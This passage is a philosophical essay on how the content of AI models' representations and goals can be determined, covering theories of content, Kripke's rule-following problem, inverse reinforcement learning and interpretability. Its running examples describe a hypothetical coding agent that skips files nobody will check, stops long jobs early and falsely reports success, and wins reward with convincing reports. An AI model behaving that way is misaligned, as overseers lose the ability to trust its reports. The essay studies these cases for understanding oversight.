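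This answer works best where text is a reliable guide to the facts. In Othello, the moves in the training data always agreed with the board. In the Kraków case, the text differs from the facts, and training preserves whichever state follows the text. The function of a model's states may therefore be to track the world on some subjects and what people write on others.

Williams notes that the human raters used in later training judge answers partly by what they mean, so this stage can give a model tasks that involve the world. Raters can still reward only what they judge to be accurate. True answers and convincing ones tend to coincide during training, much as flies and dark specks do in a frog's pond, but they differ when a rater misses an error. On Shea's approach, the choice between them depends on what explains the reward. That is working code if the grader ran the agent's code, but a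 convincing report if the grader only read the agent's report.

Strict teleological theories also imply that a system with no history represents nothing. If someone produced a trained network's exact weights by chance, the new network's states would represent nothing, even though it would answer every question and respond to every intervention just as the trained one does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes this problem as especially relevant to artificial systems.

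### Inferential role

According to inferential theories, a state's content depends on how the system uses it, particularly on which conclusions the system draws. Someone who infers both "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and infers the whole from the two parts, means by "and" what we mean by it. No object in the world has to cause the concept. Chalmers observes that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which theories based on use explain better. Many recent theories therefore combine information and use.

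An inferential role can be partial, as it is in some edited language models. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers reports that such edits may not work in reverse. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It drew some of the conclusions that someone with the new belief would draw but missed an obvious one.

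An inferential theory needs a principle for choosing which conclusions help determine what a belief is about. If all of them do, almost any difference between two models changes what all their beliefs are about, and the models can hardly ever agree or disagree. The theory also has to distinguish inferences that define a concept from mistaken ones, which is difficult even for addition.

### Plus and quus

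In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a person is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what they meant by "plus" all along. The person's past answers don't settle this, because they fit addition and "quus" equally well. Quus is a function that gives the same results as addition for every sum the person has done before, but gives 5 for 68 and 57.

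*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to neural networks. If a network has correctly added every pair of numbers below 10,000, its answers fit addition, but they also fit a version of quus with 10,000 as the threshold. Testing it on every pair below a million would only raise the threshold to a million.

The weights determine how the network would answer in untested cases, but this doesn't settle whether it means addition by "+". Even if it would give the correct sum for larger numbers too, it can accept inputs only up to some length, whereas addition applies to numbers of any size. Its dispositions also include dispositions to make errors, so they can't by themselves determine which answers are errors. Suppose the network sometimes drops a carry in twelve-digit sums, and let *f*(*x*, *y*) be whatever it would output for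 *x* and *y*. If "+" means the function that the network is disposed to compute, then "+" means *f*, and the answer with the dropped carry is correct. Considering only ideal conditions doesn't help if "ideal" just means conditions in which the network adds correctly.

Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit digit-by-digit rule for addition and tested them on 100 pairs of numbers of each length. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. A person who means addition would also do badly on 35-digit sums without paper, so sharp declines like this don't show that models have failed to acquire the rule, although Barman and colleagues regard them as evidence of this. The model's recorded steps are more revealing. They were correct for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, so a right answer was poor evidence that the model had followed the rule.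 These were open models well behind the strongest systems of 2026, which might do much better, but Kripke's question would apply even to a perfect record.

One answer to the sceptic appeals to naturalness. Addition is a more natural function than quus, so if both fit the network's behaviour equally well, the network represents addition. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) develops a related idea mathematically, using symmetries to describe what it means to extend a function consistently from short lists to longer ones. The appeal to naturalness works well against quus, which has an arbitrary threshold, but less well against a function that matches the network's actual errors, because that function fits the behaviour better than addition does, despite being less natural.

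Another answer appeals to the **best explanation** of the network's behaviour and internal workings. A network that computed quus would need a component that compared each number with the threshold and switched the answer to 5. If researchers find no such component, but find one that adds digits and passes on carries, addition explains the network better, and a dropped carry is a fault in that component. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a real case in which Nanda and colleagues examined a small network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues found that it placed the numbers around a circle and did the addition there.

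The sceptic can object that this gives us a reason to believe one hypothesis but doesn't explain what makes it true. The best response is that the mechanism makes it true, because errors are departures from what the mechanism does when all its parts work normally. This response presupposes a single mechanism and a standard for its normal working. A teleological theory could take that standard from training, but a network that relied on thousands of separate shortcuts might have no adding component whose normal working its errors could depart from.

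Kripke's own solution was social. An answer is correct if it withstands correction by a community of speakers, and no inner fact is needed. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly traces linguistic norms to the social function of language. Barman and colleagues distinguish people from models here because a model taking a test is judged only against a fixed record of past judgements, while a speaker is judged within a continuing practice. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) are more willing to extend the social account to AI. They think following a rule can depend partly on facts outside the thinker. If so, a network could be following a rule that researchers fail to find inside it.

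Kripke's argument applies to goals as well as arithmetic. An agent that has reported truthfully on every job so far might have the goal of reporting truthfully, or of doing so only on jobs with fewer than 57 files. These goals would lead to different behaviour on larger jobs, so researchers can distinguish them by testing the agent and examining its mechanism. The sceptic's problem returns only if the agent makes a false report on a large job and someone has to decide whether it failed to achieve the first goal or acted on the second.

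### Twin Earth and narrow content

In 1975, Putnam published the best-known argument that content depends on a thinker's surroundings. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that in place of water it has XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same. A person on Earth and that person's double on Twin Earth both say "water", but one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Philosophers who conclude that the two people's beliefs also differ in content are called externalists.

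Now suppose that developers on both planets train the same network on identical text and obtain identical weights. The two networks' activations will match on every input. If externalism is true and the networks have beliefs about the liquid in the sea, those beliefs are about different substances, and no record of weights and activations could show which substance each network's beliefs are about. This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, because each network's surroundings determine what its beliefs are about.

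Something similar can happen with ordinary software. Two copies of a coding agent receive the same prompt, but one has access to a company's live database and the other to a replica. Their activations may be identical up to the moment they delete "the customer table", yet they delete different tables.

Chalmers suggests that investigators can deal with externalism by adding facts about the surroundings to their evidence, or by restricting themselves to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. For example, instead of attributing a belief about water, they can attribute a belief about "the clear liquid around here", which both networks share. The two coding agents likewise share a belief about the table they have access to. Investigators can also combine these approaches, using facts about the surroundings when they have them and relatively narrow descriptions when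 they do not.

Narrow content is enough for many predictions. If both agents believe that the table they have access to is disposable, both will delete it. To find out whether that belief is true, an investigator also has to look at the database. Narrow content also requires something inside the system to make a state mean "clear" or "liquid". In a text-only model, the obvious candidates are inferential role and structure, so the difficulties with those theories apply to narrow content too.

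### From representations to beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions in informational, causal, structural and teleological theories of representation. They also discuss Fodor's requirement that a system's reasoning with its representations should resemble ordinary human reasoning. Their case that models represent something does not rely on any one theory, so it holds even if several are wrong.

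The case gives less support to any particular account of what models represent, because the theories can disagree about a single state. One such state is the skip-this-file signal discussed earlier, for which "already read" and "nobody will check" always coincided in training.

| Theory | What the signal represents |
|---|---|
| Informational | Both "already read" and "nobody will check", since they always occurred together |
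| Causal | Whichever of the two has a link to the signal that explains the other link |
| Structural | Almost anything, because one on-off signal has very little structure to match |
| Teleological | Whichever of the two explains why skipping those files earned a higher score |
| Inferential | "Already read", if the signal also leads the agent to rely on what the file contains |

Representations are also not enough for beliefs and desires, which have to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

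On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier sessions, and that several stages of training and several sets of instructions shape behaviour with no clear order of priority. The first point seems the weakest, since an employee who adopts an employer's goal still has that goal. The last is more serious, because a mix of competing tendencies may not amount to wanting anything in particular.

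They think instability may be the greatest threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single aim. One reply is that each session produces a different agent. Another is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people without believing them all. The second reply needs independent support, for instance from the model's internal states, because otherwise almost any inconsistency could count as evidence of the hidden goal.

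### Contents that people cannot express

On all these theories, a state could have a content that no human language has a word for. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data, traffic logs and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may not fit any existing category, such as disease or violence.

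A system may have such contents even if it writes in English. Cappelen and Dever argue that when a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Researchers' labels for internal states need the same scrutiny. Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* discusses a neuron that responds most strongly to a certain arrangement of pixels. People call the arrangement a dog's snout, but the neuron represents a snout only if something about the system makes it do so. *Going Whole Hog* also cites a study in which automatically generated descriptions captured a substantial range of behaviour for only a small fraction of a model's neurons. Some of the other neurons may respond to several familiar things at once, and some may have contents that people lack.

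A state's content can be determinate even if it can't be put into words. Suppose a state in a coding agent tracks a property that overlaps with both "finished" and "acceptable to the user" but matches neither. An investigator who considers only those two descriptions will find that each fits most of the evidence, and may conclude that there is no fact about which is right. But the state may have a definite content that both descriptions miss.

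Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to understand such a system. People can find a human concept that is similar to the system's concept or plays a similar part, or they can acquire the system's concept themselves. They could easily introduce a new word, "gloobish", for whatever feature makes the system's red light flash, but using it would teach them very little about the feature. To share the concept, they would have to stand in the right relation to whatever gives it its content, and what that involves depends on which theory of content is correct.

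Cappelen and Dever doubt that the same theory must apply to every kind of system. Human names may refer through chains of use because people treat names that way, and an AI system's states might get their content by another route. They still think some proposals should be rejected, such as the claim that a pet rock is saying it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. They test a proposed source of content by asking what contents are for and whether that source could serve the purpose. This test might favour different theories for different purposes. An overseer who wants to predict which files an agent will skip mainly needs to know how the agent uses its internal states, but judging whether the agent's report is true requires a theory that connects those states to the files.

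## Inferring goals from behaviour: what the mathematics allows

Interpretationists and functionalists disagree about what makes it true that an agent has a certain goal, but both expect the goal to help explain what the agent does. Computer scientists have turned the search for that goal into a mathematical problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and an algorithm looks for a policy with a high total score. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the policy is given and the task is to work out which reward function it maximises.

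The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and moves to a new state *s'*, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. It receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s'*). A discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so rewards of *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ on the first three steps have a total value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂.

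*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. In both fields, the agent's rewards and its beliefs about what each action leads to are unknown, so there are far more unknowns than data. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknown numbers, while a complete description of the agent's behaviour supplies only 20.

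### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even an investigator who knows the agent's beliefs will find many reward functions that fit its behaviour. A reward function that gives every state the same score makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any agent. Rescaling the rewards also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.

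A less obvious change is called shaping. Suppose a coding agent can open a file and then report on it, or report at once. An informed report earns 10, an uninformed one earns 4, and opening the file earns nothing. Now give each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and define a new reward:

*R'*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) + *γ*Φ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*).

Let *γ* be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 when the file is open and 0 in every other state.

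| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Reporting after opening it | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Reporting at once | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 4 |
| Total for opening, then reporting | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Total for reporting at once | 4 | 4 |

The agent opens the file under both rewards. Under the original reward, it does so to produce an informed report, which is what it values, while under the shaped reward it values opening files for its own sake and gains nothing from the report that follows. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so over a whole run the two reward totals differ only by the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect.

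Rawat and Rust describe an even less informative solution for agents that choose partly at random. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, so it fits the behaviour perfectly, but only by restating it. An agent that opens the file 90% of the time gets −0.11 for opening it and −2.30 for skipping it, and the standard model of noisy choice turns these rewards back into 90% and 10%.

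### Watching the agent in more environments

Amin and Singh ask which of these ambiguities would disappear if an investigator could choose the agent's environments. No experiment can rule out constant rewards or rescaling, and Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They call the ambiguity experimental unidentifiability when two rewards fit only because nobody has tried an environment that separates them. They show that an investigator who can set any transition probabilities can eliminate this second kind with a small, logarithmic number of environments.

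A simple case shows why so few choices are enough. Suppose three states have rewards of 0, *x* and 1, and the agent must choose between the middle state for certain and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability *q* and otherwise to the worst. It should gamble when *q* is greater than *x*. Each choice can halve the range in which *x* might lie, so ten choices are enough to find *x* to within about a thousandth.

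Rescaling the reward is harmless because it only changes the units. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because an agent with that reward is indifferent between all its options. No experiment can rule this out, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if an indifferent agent behaved as though it had one particular goal in hundreds of different environments.

Amin and Singh's result does not cover shaping, because their rewards depend on single states and a shaped reward depends on two. If rewards can depend on the next state, new environments will not reveal shaping, because the potentials cancel no matter which states the agent passes through. A different discount factor would reveal it, though investigators can rarely change how much an agent discounts the future. At *γ* = 0.3, for example, opening the file is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3 under the original reward, so the agent should report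 at once, but the shaped reward still gives 9 for opening it.

Behaviour can reveal more about a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Data from a single environment, however rich, still cannot rule out shaping of such a reward, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. But Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities fix the reward up to a constant. In the file example, a table that lists 9 for opening the file gives the right behaviour only where opening works. If the attempt crashes the session instead, an agent with the original reward will report at once, while an agent with the table will still try to open the file.

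### Dividing a policy into a planner and a goal

All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They asked how an AI system could learn from people's often irrational behaviour what they want, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide a policy into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner *p* and a reward *R* fit a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

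Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. Three especially simple pairs fit an agent that always chooses A over B:

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
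| Minimiser: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Indifferent: takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A |

The same construction works for an agent with millions of states. The reward function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else, and the minimiser's reward function reverses the signs. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the investigator knows what the agent would do in every state.

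For so simple an agent, the minimiser is probably just a notational trick. If a desire is a state that tends to bring about what is desired, then an agent that unfailingly minimises a score does not want the score to be high. The theorem matters more for agents that make mistakes. An agent might review every file on short jobs but stop early and report success on jobs with more than 50 files. Its goal may be to complete every review, with a planner that fails on long jobs. Or its planner may be flawless and its goal may be to review short jobs completely and finish long ones early. A developer would give the agent better tools on the first explanation and retrain it on the second. The agent's response to better tools would be useful evidence, but that response is also behaviour that different combinations of planner and goal could explain.

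### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

Preferring the simplest pair that fits does not rule out the three pairs in the table, because each is about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer can build each of the three pairs from the policy with a few extra lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so none of them is much more complex than the policy either.

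Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair people would consider reasonable takes longer to describe. The description has to include how strong each human bias is, such as how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and their answers vary with culture and even the order of the questions, so the policy alone does not seem to contain this information.

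This is the weakest step, and they present it as a conjecture. A pair can contain more information than a policy and still be the shortest way to generate that policy. For example, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe contain more information than a list of everything that happens, because they also imply what would have happened if things had been different. Yet they may be the shortest program for producing the list. Similarly, if an agent's behaviour comes from a compact goal and a compact planning routine, the intended pair could be the simplest.

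Their argument about opposite goals avoids this difficulty. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that first reverses its sign, and this change adds only a few characters to the program. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite. Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem, since the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy.

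The result depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction finds the smallest number in a list, the minimiser has the shorter program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that somebody could design a language in which the code for the intended pair is "0". They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to apply a planner or reverse a sign, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. To pick out the right goals by choosing a language, one would have to justify a language in which those goals have short descriptions, which is Lewis's appeal to natural properties in another form.

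Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that cannot be learned from observing the agent. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make them all the time, for example when they accept that a student can fail an exam without wanting to. The principle of charity is an assumption of the same kind.

### How much a modest assumption secures

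*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what an investigator can learn about an agent's goals by assuming something about how it chooses actions. A common assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. If such an agent chooses A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, then A is worth ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 more to it than B, and B is worth ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 more than C, in units set by how noisy its choices are. The agent's mistakes are informative here, because an agent that always chose A would reveal nothing about how it ranks B and C.

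Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour determines its reward function up to shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. All the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. An investigator who only wants to know what the agent would prefer to do in that environment can use any of them.

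Even if the investigator wrongly assumes that the planner is Boltzmann-rational, she will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, provided that the agent gives some probability to every action and takes the best ones most often. This condition excludes the minimiser and the indifferent planner. But it may not hold where the investigator most needs it. For example, if an agent wants complete reviews but usually stops early on long jobs, its most frequent action on those jobs is a mistake, and she will infer that it wants to stop early.

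The guarantees also do not carry over to new environments. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can make previously interchangeable rewards differ, in the worst case by the greatest distance their measure allows. This is a serious limitation for AI systems because giving an agent a new tool changes what its actions lead to.

### Trading belief against value

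When an investigator does not know an agent's beliefs, the agent's choices can fit almost any belief, because different values can make up for different probabilities. For example, an agent may be indifferent between a ticket that pays a pound if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a pound if it stays dry. It may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value a pound equally in all weather. Or it may give rain a probability of 0.8 and value a pound only a quarter as much when it rains, which makes the tickets equally valuable because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1. Any other probability between 0 and 1 also fits, with suitably adjusted values.

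Watching the agent learn does not separate the two explanations. Suppose it hears a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. If its probability of rain was 0.5, it should rise to 2/3, which makes the rain ticket worth 2/3 and the dry ticket 1/3. If its probability was 0.8, it should rise to 8/9, which makes the rain ticket worth 8/9 × 0.25 = 2/9 and the dry ticket 1/9. The rain ticket is worth twice as much as the dry ticket either way, so the agent will make the same choices.

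Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour, so investigators usually assume they know one and infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server cares only about winning the game. With some further restrictions, the researchers could infer servers' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and infer their values. Both assumptions are risky for a coding agent that claims to have done more than it has, since its goal is in dispute and it may be wrong about what it has done.

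A known goal and accurate beliefs about the training environment can still leave an agent's choices elsewhere open. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that picks one of two treatments to maximise an outcome score. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects the score and the patient's blood pressure. Now suppose a hospital uses it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the system might have:

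| Average score | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With blood pressure fixed, on model M | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With blood pressure fixed, on model N | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models match everything that happened in training, including how often each score occurred with each blood pressure, but they make different predictions about what would happen to patients whose blood pressure the drug had changed. The system will give these patients Treatment 1 if it has model M and Treatment 0 if it has model N. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the training data restrict the system's estimate of Treatment 1's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the data underdetermine which treatment it will choose. Observing the system's choice for such patients would show which treatment it prefers.

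Bellot and colleagues assume that a model of the world guides the system's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports part of this assumption by proving that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have a policy that encodes a model of its environment. The proof does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows.

### Interpretations for every system

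*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which was inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, combines belief and goal in a single mathematical object to study every possible interpretation of a system at once. An interpretation consists of an imagined environment and a condition for success in it. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one. An interpretation fits a system if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

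Every system has at least one interpretation that fits, although it may be trivial. For example, an interpretation in which success is impossible fits any system, because all behaviour is then equally good. A more informative interpretation makes the system's actual behaviour the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. For any deterministic system, one can imagine an environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. Even a stone can be interpreted this way, as staying still because moving would make it fail. A system that tosses a coin to choose between opening file A and opening file B has no such interpretation, because if tossing the coin is optimal, always opening A must be just as good.

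The theorem shows that an interpretation can determine a system's behaviour. The converse does not follow, because many interpretations of very different kinds can single out the same deterministic system. The theorem also divides systems in a way that has little to do with whether they have goals. A language model that samples its next token at random falls on one side, and the same model falls on the other if the software always takes the most probable token. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems in principle.

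Limits on a system's abilities change the result. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) discusses a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver must take the second of two identical motorway exits but cannot remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds in a quarter of cases. No other strategy without memory does as well, so random behaviour is uniquely optimal here.

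Requiring beliefs to change sensibly with new evidence does not exclude strange interpretations of systems without such limits, because every interpretation that fits now has an updated version that fits after the next step. Oddly, this updating treats the system as not having succeeded yet. In one of McGregor and colleagues' examples, an agent has a 90% chance of being in a situation that it reaches only after succeeding. Because it needs to succeed just once, it should act as if it were certainly in the other situation. An observer could easily mistake this for a false belief.

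McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not rank interpretations, and they suspect that it would rarely be useful to explain an agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes any other behaviour would fail. Dennett's requirement that a real pattern compress the data does not exclude such an explanation, because if a short program generates the agent's behaviour, "do what this program does, or fail" is only slightly longer than the program.

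### Whether the internals settle the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider in an appendix whether looking inside an agent would reveal its goal. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game rather than folding. She may want to win the money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this round, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief.

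Alice's program could settle the question. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 0.5, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below 0.5, she wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the variable labelled as her chance of winning in the second program is really her chance of losing. The program then calls when she is unlikely to lose, so she wants the money.

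A neural network's activations have no such names, but investigators can sometimes work out what they represent by using cases whose answers they know. For example, if the number went up when someone showed Alice that Bob had a weak hand, that would be good evidence that it represented her chance of winning.

Interventions can also provide evidence about a planner that behaviour cannot. A planner is a rule for turning any reward into a policy, but an agent's behaviour shows only what it does with the reward it has. If the agent stores its reward in a separate component, researchers can change the stored values and see how the policy changes. Suppose the agent that always chooses A has a stored value of 1 for A and 0 for B. If it switches to B when researchers swap these values, it is not indifferent to them. No such experiment can distinguish a maximiser whose stored 1 stands for a reward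 of 1 from a minimiser whose stored 1 stands for a reward of −1, but these descriptions differ only in notation, because they predict the same behaviour for any stored values.

The same method could help explain why the agent stops early on long jobs. If its stored values favour finishing the review, the fault lies in its planning, perhaps because it loses track of which files are left. If they favour stopping, the agent is acting in line with its goals when it stops early.

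A language model need not have a separate component that stores a reward. The score used to train the model is not part of it. Something inside the model may act as a stored reward, or the model's behaviour may come from many learned habits, none of which ranks outcomes. In the second case, there is no planner and reward to find, and any division of the policy into the two is imposed by the investigator. Even if the model has a stored reward, finding it requires deciding which activations carry out which steps of the computation.

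## Inferring computations from activations: how many explanations fit

To show that some of a network's activations store a goal or a belief, an investigator has to explain the computation those activations are part of. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations from a network's weights and activations. They can intervene anywhere in the network, which gives them far more evidence than behaviour alone, but several incompatible explanations often fit that evidence equally well.

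### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers met a version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, which we can number 1 to 4. If we label states 1 and 3 "A", state 2 "B" and state 4 "C", the rock has passed through the program's states in the right order. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against loose definitions of running a program. If a labelling is enough, a rock or a wall runs any program we like, and saying that a brain or a network runs a particular one is uninformative.

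The usual reply is that the labels cover only what actually happened. A program also determines what would have happened with a different input, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers added that a program's state normally has several parts, such as the separate values it holds in memory. To run the program, an object must have a matching part for each, and those parts must affect one another the way the program's parts do.

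Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this reply with a mathematical theory of causes. On their account, a network runs an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, possibly after someone has re-described its activations. The basic condition for causal abstraction is that interventions on the high-level description must have the same effects as interventions on the low-level system, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

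### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers usually test this condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations that supposedly store a variable of the algorithm. They then run it on another input, called the base, and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones. Finally, they make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the two outputs agree.

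Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, with weights set by hand, that can illustrate the test. It receives two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, the four neurons in the first layer compute

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

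If the first pair matches, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Writing *p* for *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* for *h*₃ + *h*₄, the remaining layers compute

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)),

and the answer is yes when *y* is 0. To test whether *h*₁ and *h*₂ store the result of the first check, we can copy them from one run to another:

| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Network | Algorithm |
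|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Source: 1, 0 and 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Base, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

After the swap, the algorithm has "no match" for both pairs, so it outputs yes, and so does the network. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. The algorithm and the network give the same output for all of them, so the accuracy is 100%.

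Trained networks tend to spread a single quantity over many neurons. In an earlier study, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on a version of this task and could not match the algorithm's steps to any groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means describing the same list of numbers along different axes. A rotation is one example of an alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes activations. Researchers make the swap in the new description, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network finish its run. They train the map to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's, so a high score may be partly due to the map.

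### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation.

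Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interpret each neuron in it. The team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that matched each neuron's activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

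The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where its steps might occur. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Counting only minimal mappings leaves out any that another mapping already covers. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test gave no reason to prefer either one.

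As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues had to skip circuits that used most of the network.

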